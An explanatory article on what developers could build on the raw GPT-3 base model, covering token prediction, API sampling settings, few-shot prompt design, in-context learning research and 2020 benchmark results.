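# What could and could not be built on GPT-3 as a raw text predictor

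## What GPT-3 was and what developers were given

GPT-3 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI introduced in 2020. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and estimates what is likely to come next. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only on that task, with no further training in following instructions, answering questions or pleasing users. Researchers call a model in this state a base model. The chatbots most people know today came later and received a good deal of extra training. From June 2020, OpenAI let outside developers send text to GPT-3 over the internet and receive its continuation, which they tried to use to build search tools, summarisers, translators and writing aids.

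### Predicting the next token

GPT-3 reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token is usually a common word or a piece of a longer one, and punctuation marks have tokens of their own. GPT-3 took over its set of tokens from its predecessor, GPT-2. (Splitting text in this way later caused trouble with spelling and arithmetic.)

Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. To write, a program picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage of *n* tokens is the product of the individual steps:

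$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This is an identity of probability theory and holds for any text whatever. The approximation lies in the model's estimate of each factor.

Take the sentence "The dog barked." and count each word and the full stop as one token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as the start of a document, "dog" 0.02 after "The", "barked" 0.25 after "The dog", and the full stop 0.5 after that. The probability of the sentence is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.00025. Such products soon become too small to handle, so researchers work with logarithms and average over the tokens. The result is the loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

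$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

For the dog sentence, the four terms are 2.30, 3.91, 1.39 and 0.69, and their average is about 2.07. Nearly half of the loss comes from "dog", because many other nouns could have appeared there. A model that gave "dog" a higher probability would have a lower loss on this sentence, but it would have less probability left for "cat", "man" and the other possible words.

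The loss is an average that weights every token equally. A digit in a drug dose counts as much as the word "the", although an error in the digit could kill somebody. The formula also has no term for truth or usefulness. If people write a falsehood more often than its correction, a model lowers its loss by giving the falsehood the higher probability.

Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power *L*. The dog sentence has a perplexity of about 8, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, an old collection of English text. The best earlier model tested under the same conditions had 35.8. The collection was chosen because it predates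 the modern internet, and several more common test sets were in GPT-3's training data.

### The model and its training text

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Brown and colleagues put this at ten times the size of any earlier language model, excluding "sparse" models, which use only some of their weights at a time. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. GPT-3 is a transformer, a neural network that computes each prediction by repeatedly combining information from the tokens so far, in this case through 96 successive layers. Apart from a change in how some layers use earlier tokens, its architecture is a much larger version of GPT-2's.

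OpenAI trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Training updated the largest model's weights after every 3.2 million tokens, roughly 100,000 times in all. Across the eight sizes, the loss fell smoothly as the computing power used for training increased, and OpenAI hypothesized that useful abilities would improve as the loss fell.

The training text came from five collections:

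| Collection | Share of training | Times seen | Size (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered (web pages) | 60% | 0.44 | 410 |
| WebText2 (web pages found through links) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 |
| Books1 (books from the internet) | 8% | 1.9 | 12 |
| Books2 (books from the internet) | 8% | 0.43 | 55 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 |

Common Crawl is a public archive of the web. The GPT-3 team took its monthly collections from 2016 to 2019, kept the pages that most resembled text they already considered good, and removed near-duplicates. This cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They also sampled their sources unevenly. Wikipedia supplied well under 1% of the available tokens but 3% of what the model saw in training, while the model saw less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues accepted a little overfitting (learning particular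 passages too closely) in exchange for better text. The loss treats all tokens alike, so judgements of quality entered the training only through the team's choice of text.

OpenAI also tried to remove from the training data the questions in the tests it planned to use. A bug in the filter left some in, and by the time OpenAI found it, retraining the model would have cost too much.

All eight models had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 English words. This was the most text they could take into account at once, and it included both the prompt, which the developer supplied, and the completion, which the model added. A prompt of 1,900 tokens therefore left room for 148 tokens of completion. Anything a developer wanted the model to use that wasn't already in its weights had to fit in the window.

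### A request to the API

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened a private beta of its API, which let other companies' programs call the model. In the launch post, OpenAI (2020) described the API as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface. The customer sent any text, and the API returned a completion, "attempting to match the pattern you gave it". A developer could "program" it by putting a few examples in the prompt, a method now known as few-shot prompting. OpenAI also mentioned training on a customer's own data, but in the first weeks beta users generally had only the prompt to work with.

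OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers. One of its reasons was that the models were too expensive for smaller firms to run themselves. Another was that it could cut off a customer who misused an API but could not recall a model once it was released.

Changelog's *OpenAI now has an API* reprinted a sample request from the launch. The request has only five parts: the model's name ("davinci"), a prompt, a stop sequence, a temperature of 0.9, and a limit of 100 tokens. OpenAI's later reference page for the service, *Create completion*, explains these settings and several others, though some of its limits may differ from those of 2020.

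Suppose a developer wants a slogan for a shop. The prompt might consist of two lines, "Product: wool socks" and then "Slogan:". The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Temperature, written *T*, controls how those scores *z* become the probabilities used for the draw:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour the likeliest tokens more strongly, and higher values spread the chances out. If only three tokens were in the running, the effect would look like this:

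| Next token | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Soft | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| The | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The formula is undefined at zero, so by convention a temperature of zero means always taking the most likely token. A developer would set the temperature high to get ten different slogans, and at or near zero to extract dates from invoices.

Top-p is another way to limit the draw. The API ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and ignores the rest. With *p* = 0.8 and the middle column above, "Warm" and "Soft" remain and "The" is excluded. OpenAI advises changing temperature or top-p, but not both. In *Cheat Sheet*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum combined them by having the raw davinci model write a poem with top-p at 0.1 and a temperature of 2, which by itself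 would have produced nonsense. The poem followed the model's top choices until the fourth line.

Without a stopping rule, the model keeps writing after the slogan. It may start a new line with "Product: cotton gloves" and write a slogan for those, because a prompt like this is likely to come from a list of products. A developer can prevent this by setting the line break as the stop sequence, so that generation ends at the first line break and the API returns the text before it. The length limit is cruder because it ends the completion after a set number of tokens, even mid-sentence. The default on the reference page is 16 tokens, and the prompt plus the limit cannot exceed the context window.

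The API could also return the log-probability of each token the model wrote and of the most likely alternatives. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave a token, so if "Warm" had a probability of 0.6, its log-probability would be −0.51. According to the same forum user, these values are calculated before temperature and top-p are applied, so they reflect the model's original probabilities however random the sampling was. For some purposes they were more useful than the text. On multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the offered answers instead of having it write one. They usually compared probabilities per token so that long answers weren't penalized for their length.

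Another setting, "best_of", made the API generate several completions and return the one with the highest log-probability per token (the negative of the training loss). This favored the most predictable completion, which may not make the best slogan.

### What the request left out

In 2020, a developer's instructions, a few examples and a user's question all reached davinci in one prompt, as a single sequence of tokens. The only boundaries were the labels and line breaks the developer had typed, and a user could type the same ones. Chat services now divide a request into messages with roles, so that a system message holds the developer's standing instructions and the user's words travel separately. OpenAI added a chat interface of this kind in March 2023, and by July it carried 97% of the company's API traffic for GPT models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. One reason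 OpenAI gave for the change was safety, since separating user text from instructions makes it harder for a user to slip in text that overrides the developer's instructions, which is called prompt injection.

GPT-3 retained nothing from one call to the next. Its weights stayed the same, and earlier prompts did not affect later completions. To hold a conversation, a program had to store the transcript, send it again with every turn, and decide what to cut once it outgrew the context window.

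The API reported why the text had ended. On the reference page, "length" means that the completion reached the limit, and "stop" means that it reached a stop sequence or a natural stopping point. For a base model, the natural stopping point is a special token that separated documents in training, so producing it amounts to predicting that the document ends there. Neither value indicates that the task is done, so developers had to check the result themselves. In the sock example, a line break triggers "stop" whether the line before it holds a slogan, half a slogan or nothing.

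### Which model "GPT-3" refers to

OpenAI later released several further-trained models with names very similar to davinci, and many findings that writers credit to "GPT-3" are about those models. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) describes two branches of models descended from davinci. OpenAI trained one branch further on examples of good responses to instructions, which led to text-davinci-001, and the other on computer code, which led to the Codex models. In 2022, OpenAI released code-davinci-002, which became the base for a new generation called GPT-3.5. OpenAI used that base to make text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003.

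| API name | What it was |
|---|---|
| davinci | The raw 2020 model, 175 billion parameters |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 with instruction training |
| code-davinci-002 | A newer base model for code and text |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 with instruction training |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 with training on human preferences added |
| davinci-002 | A 2023 base model that replaced davinci |

The last row is easy to misread, since davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 are three different models. For part of 2022, OpenAI sold access to text-davinci-002 but had not yet made the name GPT-3.5 public, so a researcher who used the model could write "GPT-3" in good faith.

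Instruction-trained models and base models can respond differently even to a trivial request. The example on OpenAI's reference page sends "Say this is a test" to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an instruction-trained model, which replies "This is indeed a test". A base model treats the same words as the beginning of a document, so it might continue with a reply that obeys them or with the rest of a sentence about a school examination. A success by text-davinci-002 in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about what a developer could have built on davinci in 2020, and a failure by davinci is weak evidence about the later models. Code-davinci-002 is also hard to compare with davinci. It was a text predictor too, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists it among the base models, but its training included a large amount of code that davinci's lacked.

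### Retirement

OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would retire the original models, and on 4 January 2024 it shut down davinci, the smaller ada, babbage and curie, and the text-davinci series. (OpenAI's list gives two shutdown dates for code-davinci-002, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024.) OpenAI planned to switch programs that still requested "davinci" to davinci-002 automatically, so output labelled "davinci" from after 4 January 2024 probably came from davinci-002.

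That successor was also a raw predictor, with no training in following instructions, according to OpenAI's *davinci-002* page. But its knowledge ran to September 2021, about two years past davinci's, and it cost $2 per million tokens, compared with davinci's final price of $20. It can replace the 2020 model in experiments on base models generally, but its output can't establish what davinci itself would have written.

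OpenAI scheduled davinci-002 for shutdown on 28 September 2026 and appears to have shut it down on time. The volunteer-run tracker endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* and Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) both give that day as the end of support. By mid-November OpenAI had dropped the model from its list of upcoming shutdowns, although the reference page for completions still listed it as an option. With both models gone from the standard API, outside researchers can no longer rerun a 2020 prompt or test whether a better one would have worked, so the evidence on raw GPT-3 is limited to what people recorded while it was running.

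## How a prompt turns prediction into a task

Raw GPT-3 had no command for translating, sorting or summarising, so a developer had to write the beginning of a document in which the result would naturally come next and let the model continue.

### The task as an unfinished document

A shop might want to sort its customers' messages by department. One workable prompt imitates a log in which somebody has already sorted a few:

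```
Message: The parcel arrived crushed.
Department: Deliveries

Message: You charged my card twice.
Department: Billing

Message: How do I reset my password?
Department:
```

The shop's program sends everything up to the last colon, with the temperature at zero and a line break as the stop sequence. In each finished entry a short department name follows the second label, so a department name is the most likely continuation. The program reads the name and forwards the message. The prompt contains no description of the task. Without the two finished entries, the last two lines could come from a contact form or an office directory, and the model might continue with "Customer Services, Room 4". The prompt would also give no indication of what this shop calls its departments. Even the longer prompt doesn't include a name for technical help, so a careful developer would add an example message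 for every department.

Brown and colleagues classified prompts by the number of worked examples they contained. A zero-shot prompt held only an instruction in ordinary language, a one-shot prompt added a single example, and a few-shot prompt held as many examples as the context window allowed, typically 10 to 100. They drew the examples at random from each benchmark's training set and separated them with one or two line breaks. More examples usually helped, but not always, so where possible they first tried several numbers of examples on a separate set of questions and used the number that worked best.

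The examples, the new message and the reply must all fit in the context window, and thirty examples of 60 tokens each would fill most of it. Zero-shot prompts save that space, but Brown and colleagues thought they were unfairly hard in some cases. Even a person asked only for a table of world records in the 200 metres would not know what format to use or what to include.

OpenAI also formatted some of its own test prompts as answer keys. The prompt for one pronoun test opened with the title "Final Exam with Answer Key", and a reading test began "READING COMPREHENSION ANSWER KEY". The text after a question is normally correct in an answer key, but may be a guess or a joke in a forum thread. A model that has learned from both should therefore put more probability on the right answer after an answer-key heading, although Brown and colleagues did not report how much these titles helped.

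### LAMBADA and the missing instruction

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which requires using the context of the whole paragraph. The task suits a text predictor, except that nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must also be the last. After "Alice went to visit her friend", the words "Bob", "in" and "who" are all good continuations, but "in" and "who" would extend the sentence. A plain language model spreads its probability over all of them, which lowers its score. Earlier researchers had partly dealt with this by banning common words that tend to continue a sentence.

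Brown and colleagues instead turned each passage into a fill-in-the-blank exercise, with a gap at the end, an arrow, and then the missing word. After several such exercises, a single word is the obvious continuation after the next arrow.

| Setting | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier results | 68.0% | 8.63 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot (plain passage) | 76.2% | 3.00 |
| GPT-3, one-shot (fill-in-the-blank) | 72.5% | 3.35 |
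| GPT-3, few-shot (fill-in-the-blank) | 86.4% | 1.92 |

With several examples, the model's uncertainty about the last word fell from the equivalent of three equally likely choices to fewer than two. The examples showed the model that the answer is one word long and ends the sentence, but they contained none of the answers to the test passages.

Models of every size did worse with one example in the new layout than with the plain passage. The comparison is not quite clean, because the one-shot test changed the layout as well as adding an example. Brown and colleagues suggested that the models needed several examples to recognise the pattern. In the few-shot setting, the smallest model's accuracy was still almost 20 points below its zero-shot score. The unusual layout therefore lowered accuracy at first and helped only models that could pick up the pattern.

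GPT-3's training text also accidentally included some LAMBADA passages. Leaving them out of the test changed accuracy by no more than half a point, so memorising probably explains little of the gain.

A similar problem arose with news writing. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a plausible first sentence of a news story, it often continued with replies or follow-up tweets, as though the sentence were a tweet. News made up a much smaller share of its training text than it did for some earlier models built to write news, and many tweets are also a single punchy sentence about an event. When the researchers put three complete articles before the new title and subtitle, the model reliably produced short news articles.

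### Choosing an answer by its probability

On most multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues simply compared the per-token probabilities of the offered answers. This has a weakness, since some phrases are likely almost anywhere and can win on familiarity alone. On three tests they therefore divided each answer's probability by the probability of the same words after a bare "Answer:" or "A:", with no question in front:

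$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{P(a\mid\text{question})}{P(a\mid\text{“Answer:”})}$$

One of these tests, the science test ARC, includes a question about a boy who wants to warm his hands by rubbing them: which skin surface will produce the most heat? With invented probabilities, the correction works like this:

| Answer | After the question | After "Answer:" alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry palms | 0.0020 | 0.00001 | 200 |
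| wet palms | 0.0030 | 0.00003 | 100 |
| palms covered with oil | 0.0001 | 0.000002 | 50 |

"Wet palms" has the higher raw probability. But it was already three times as likely as "dry palms" without the question, and adding the question raised the probability of "dry palms" by a larger factor. In logarithms, the score is the answer's log-probability with the question minus its log-probability without it. Brown and colleagues used this score on ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE because it raised accuracy on practice questions there, but they had no general rule for when it would help.

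The names of the answers mattered too. For yes-or-no classification, the researchers used words such as "True" and "False" rather than 1 and 0, because the words already have a suitable meaning in ordinary text. For Winograd problems, in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, they compared the probability of the same ending after each possible answer. In one problem, Grace has traded her sweater for somebody's jacket, and one of the two garments "looks dowdy on her". The researchers wrote one version with "the sweater" in place of the pronoun and one with "the jacket", then checked which made "looks dowdy on her" more probable. Because the ending is the same in both versions, its length and familiarity cannot favour either answer.

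A developer could use this kind of scoring whenever the possible answers formed a short list. The shop could score each of its department names and would never get a reply outside the list, but it could not use scoring to write a new slogan. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test is also a poor guide to how often a freely written answer would be usable, because a model that only ranks four given answers cannot drift into writing something else, such as a tweet.

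### The craft of writing prompts

In 2020, most practical knowledge about prompts circulated on blogs and social media, where users of the API and of a text-adventure game built on GPT-3 posted what had worked. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) drew on this knowledge in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They reasoned that because GPT-3 was trained to approximate how people continue texts, a prompt-writer should look for a text that a person would continue by doing the task.

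Users wrote prompts by imagining that the text they wanted already existed, then working out where it would have appeared and what would have come before it. A plain-language summary, for example, might follow a parent's remark that a child had asked what a passage meant. A bare instruction to summarise is rarer in ordinary writing, and more kinds of text can follow it.

It also helped to include the start of the desired output in the prompt. A request for a literary parody could produce one-line reviews of famous novels, or fan fiction with a long preface by its supposed author, because the titles of parodies also appear in those kinds of text. Adding two or three sentences of actual parody to the prompt usually fixed this. The same method works with a single word, as when a prompt ends in "Department:" and the model completes the line.

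Prompts worked best without irrelevant detail. Writers seldom mention things for no reason, so a model trained on their work tends to bring a stray remark back into the story. Spelling mistakes could also make the output worse, since text that starts carelessly is more likely to continue that way.

Reynolds and McDonell added a useful test for a finished prompt, which is whether it rules out unwanted continuations as well as fitting the wanted one. In their example, "Translate French to English:" is followed by a French sentence. GPT-3's most common failure was to write a second French sentence, which is reasonable if the passage to be translated has more than one. A line break after the sentence, or an instruction that refers to "this French sentence", makes a translation more likely. Quotation marks around the sentence also help, although a longer French passage could contain quotation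 marks of its own. The safest choice was a layout in which almost any sensible continuation would be a translation.

Reynolds and McDonell said prompting is difficult because the model's probabilities cover every writer who might have produced the prompt. A vague prompt can therefore draw quite different replies on different runs, as if from different people. A prompt that asks for a patient, thorough explanation that also corrects mistakes may produce a comic scene in which an exasperated expert calls everything wrong. They recommended staging a conversation between a teacher and a student, a familiar situation in which those qualities appear together.

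Enthusiasts found nearly all of this advice by trial and error, and they had more reason to post striking successes than failures. Translation is one of the few cases where someone measured the effect.

### A translation prompt without examples

Reynolds and McDonell had two of OpenAI's smaller models, Babbage and Curie, translate from French to English. They compared the GPT-3 paper's prompts with two of their own. The "simple colon" prompt has "French:" and the sentence on one line, and only "English:" on the next. The "master translator" prompt has a French phrase followed by the statement that "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Higher scores are better.

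| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-3 paper's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt with two labels, a colon and no examples scored 33.3, compared with 27.9 for ten examples in the original format. Babbage did slightly worse with the colon prompt than with those ten examples, but the master translator prompt beat the ten examples on both models. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt barely improved the scores.

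A single example lowered the colon prompt's score on both models, much as it had on LAMBADA. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that the model was treating the example as part of a continuing story, so the example's subject matter appeared in the next translation. Ten examples on unrelated subjects are harder to read as a single story.

Reynolds and McDonell also noticed that in many of the zero-shot failures with OpenAI's prompt, the model hadn't attempted a translation. It had written another French sentence, or a row of underscores as if for a pupil to fill in. An average score doesn't distinguish these failures from poor translations. A model that translates well but attempts only half of the sentences may score about the same as one that translates all of them poorly, and a better prompt layout will help only the first. Reynolds and McDonell recommended that benchmarks report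 scores with and without failures to attempt the task.

The experiment covers only one language pair, because time and money were short, and leaves out davinci. None of Reynolds and McDonell's prompts reached the scores that the GPT-3 paper had reported with 64 examples, which were 36.4 and 38.3 for the models they took to be Babbage and Curie. They could not run 64 examples through the API, and when they tried to reproduce the paper's one-shot scores, their results were 7 to 10 points too low. They may also have matched the models wrongly, since they took Babbage to have 6.7 billion parameters and Curie 13 billion, while later researchers put them at 1.3 and 6.7 billion. The comparisons within their own runs don't depend on the models' sizes. Those comparisons are good evidence that the models could do better than OpenAI's zero-shot results suggested, but weaker evidence that examples are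 unnecessary.

### Examples as evidence about the task

Ten pairs of translated sentences are far too few to teach anyone French. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the examples in a prompt mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned. Brown and colleagues had earlier left the question open, describing a range from recognising a familiar task in a new format to learning a skill from scratch. They thought GPT-3's place in that range might vary by task.

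Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the first idea a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The parts of a training document are related to each other. A short biography, for example, usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that identifies the text as a biography early on will predict the rest better. Training on prediction therefore rewards guessing what kind of document a text belongs to. In the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the first two lines point to the part of a biography that gives nationalities, which makes "Polish" the most likely next word.

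If the possible kinds of document are called tasks, the model's prediction is a weighted average over them:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{task}}P(\text{answer}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\,P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})$$

Examples in the prompt change the weights in the last factor. Suppose the intended task starts with odds of 1 to 99 against everything else the prompt could be, and each example is five times more likely under that task than under the alternatives. Each example then multiplies the odds by five, so after *n* examples they are 5ⁿ to 99. The last column of the table uses two more invented numbers, an 80% chance that the model answers correctly when it is doing the intended task and a 10% chance otherwise.

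| Examples | Probability of the intended task | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 5% | 13% |
| 2 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 56% | 49% |
| 4 | 86% | 70% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% |

Accuracy rises from 11% to 78%, although the model has learned nothing new about the task. Adding more examples cannot raise accuracy above 80%. A better prompt can replace some of the examples because it gives the task better odds at the start. If the odds start even, two examples raise the task's probability to 96%.

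Real prompts are less tidy because a list of solved examples is an unusual document. In a biography, "German" is followed by an occupation and hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi". Each join between examples is therefore some evidence against the intended task. If each join halves the odds of that task, an example multiplies them by 2.5 instead of 5, and five examples raise the probability to only about 50%. If the joins lower the odds more than the examples raise them, adding examples makes the intended task less likely. Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the prediction becomes as good as possible with enough examples, as long as the evidence for the task inside each example outweighs the evidence against it from the join. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence without adding joins.

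To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five hidden patterns and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When all of the training text came from a single pattern, adding examples made no difference. In some settings the first few examples lowered accuracy and later ones restored it. They suspected that the prompt's unfamiliar structure interfered with prediction at first, and cited GPT-3's results on LAMBADA as a parallel.

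The proof assumes a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly, which GPT-3 had not, and the five artificial patterns differ greatly from web text. Some researchers reject the Bayesian account altogether. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on eliciting expert knowledge from language models, cites experiments in which models broke the rule that a Bayesian learner's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to hold after the next observation. The account may still roughly describe how examples shift a model between tasks, but a developer could not rely on exact calculations like those in the table.

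*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) extended the theory to awkward instructions. Speakers of Indian English, for example, may write "revert" for "reply", while in programming text the word usually means "undo". In the paper's analysis, one odd instruction counts against the intended task only once, however often the prompt repeats it, so enough good examples can outweigh it. A different odd wording in every example can count against the task each time. The guarantee applies to an idealised predictor, and a real model may behave differently. If it held for the shop's prompt, a peculiar label would matter less than one that keeps changing.

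### What happens when the labels are wrong

If examples only identify a task, their answers shouldn't have to be correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using prompts with 16 examples and replacing the correct answers with ones picked at random from the permitted set. In the shop's log, this would mean assigning the old messages to departments at random. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all models, averaging 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Prompts with randomly answered examples still did much better than prompts with no examples.

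Other changes to the examples did more harm. When Min and colleagues swapped the example inputs for unrelated sentences, most models lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the answers with random English words, models that had to predict the answer directly lost 5 to 16 points. Showing inputs without answers, or answers without inputs, was about as bad as showing no examples, or worse. The models apparently used the examples mainly to pick up what kind of input to expect, which answers were permitted, and that each input is followed by an answer. These are quick to pick up, which may be why accuracy improved little beyond eight examples.

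Min and colleagues wrote that such models do not learn new tasks from a prompt under a strict definition of learning, but acknowledged that adapting to the format and the range of answers could also count as learning. Their finding suggests that a developer with plenty of unsorted messages and no sorted ones could label the messages with random departments and still get much of the benefit of a few-shot prompt.

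Their evidence on the raw model is more limited than their main result suggests. They tested davinci on only six of the datasets, with three random draws of examples, and the follow-up tests on inputs and formats used GPT-J and MetaICL, which have 6 billion and 0.8 billion parameters. There were also large exceptions to the averages. On one set of financial phrases, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

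Random labels are also a mild test. In a task with two possible answers, about half of them will be right by chance, so they don't teach a rival rule as reversed labels do. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the prompt, marking positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored the answers against the correct labels, so a model that ignores the examples keeps its usual accuracy, and one that follows them drops well below 50%.

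When every label in the examples was reversed, the accuracy of raw GPT-3, at all four sizes, fell to about the level of guessing and stayed there. The model had evidently registered the labels, or its accuracy would have held up, but it could not adopt the opposite rule. Text-davinci-002, a later model with instruction training, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed examples. Wei and colleagues attributed the difference to size and classed all of the GPT-3 models as "small". That is hard to check because OpenAI had not published the sizes of its later models. Google's PaLM models are easier to compare because they share their training data. Raw PaLM fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-trained version never went below guessing. Instruction training is therefore unlikely to have enabled text-davinci-002 to follow reversed labels.

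The team also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn the rule only from the examples. On two of the datasets, OpenAI's earlier code models scored near chance, while code-davinci-002, a later base model, scored above 80%. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that reversed labels usually made predictions significantly worse, averaged over 100 runs. Min and colleagues' result therefore holds for random labels, but models generally use the pairing of inputs and answers, and some later ones use it heavily.

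Researchers now distinguish task recognition from task learning. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a review of this work, explains that recognition can succeed even with wrong labels, while in task learning a model picks up a pairing that its training did not supply. The 2020 model was much better at recognition. If a shop's "Returns" department dealt with returning customers, the shop would have had trouble getting davinci to use that meaning, however many examples it supplied. Renaming the department in the prompt would probably have worked better.

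### Tasks that were not in the training text

In the Bayesian account, a task that never occurred in training has prior odds of zero, and no number of examples can raise them. Xie and colleagues saw this when they built prompts from patterns absent from their artificial training data, and examples no longer helped.

Tong and colleagues pointed out that a model can get around the problem when a new task breaks down into familiar steps, such as extracting a field, converting it and checking the result. The model can carry out each step even if it was never trained on the whole task. But errors accumulate, so if each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. Their analysis also assumes that somebody has already found the right steps.

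The best evidence that GPT-3 itself learned from prompts comes from word puzzles that Brown and colleagues invented because such puzzles were unlikely to appear on the web. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word with a random space or punctuation mark inserted between its letters. It solved 8% with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues concluded that it did seem to learn the task from the prompt, though they could not be certain that the training text contained nothing similar. Garbled words are common on the web, so GPT-3 may have been applying a skill it already had to a new format. In another puzzle, it had to restore words spelled backwards, and it failed more than 99% of the time however many examples it was given.

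GPT-3 could also use invented words. When the prompt defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote a sentence about receiving one from an uncle and playing it at home. Its training text already included sentences about instruments, so this looks more like recombining familiar parts than a new skill.

Nobody can search GPT-3's training text thoroughly enough to show that a skill was missing from it. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) instead trained language models only on English text published before 1931, when there were no programming languages. The largest, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, not far from GPT-3's 300 billion. The researchers showed these models a few randomly chosen Python functions and gave them problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test, with 100 attempts at each.

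The models wrote a few correct programs, each either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had some grasp of inverse operations. Models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better.

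Counting a problem as solved after one success in 100 attempts is generous, and a developer who sent a single request would have seen fewer successes. The date filter also let some later text through, since Talkie could describe laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed after 1932, but stray pages of that sort would not have taught it Python. This evidence suggests that a handful of examples can get a base model to adapt what it has already learned, but can do very little more. The success rate rose slowly with model size, so a model of this kind with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters might have solved somewhat more problems.

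## What the raw model did well and badly in 2020

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing language systems. For each one they also listed the best fine-tuned system, whose weights had been trained further on that task, usually with thousands of worked examples or more. GPT-3 had at most about a hundred examples in its prompt. In 2026 the makers of leading models seldom report such tests, preferring long programming and research tasks, but these scores are still the most systematic record of the raw 2020 model.

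| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| CoQA | Answer a chain of questions about a passage, in any wording | 85.0 F1 | 90.7 F1 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| French to English | Translate sentences | 39.2 BLEU | 35.0 BLEU |
| English to French | Translate sentences | 32.6 BLEU | 45.6 BLEU |
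| Natural Questions | Answer questions that people typed into a search engine | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| SuperGLUE | Average over eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| RACE-h | Answer multiple-choice questions from high-school English exams | 46.8% | 90.0% |
| QuAC | Answer a student's questions by picking out parts of a text | 44.3 F1 | 74.4 F1 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

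F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the expected answer is "only on moonlit nights" and the model writes "on moonlit nights", all of its words are correct (precision 1) and it has three of the four expected words (recall 0.75). F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times1\times0.75}{1.75}\approx0.86$$

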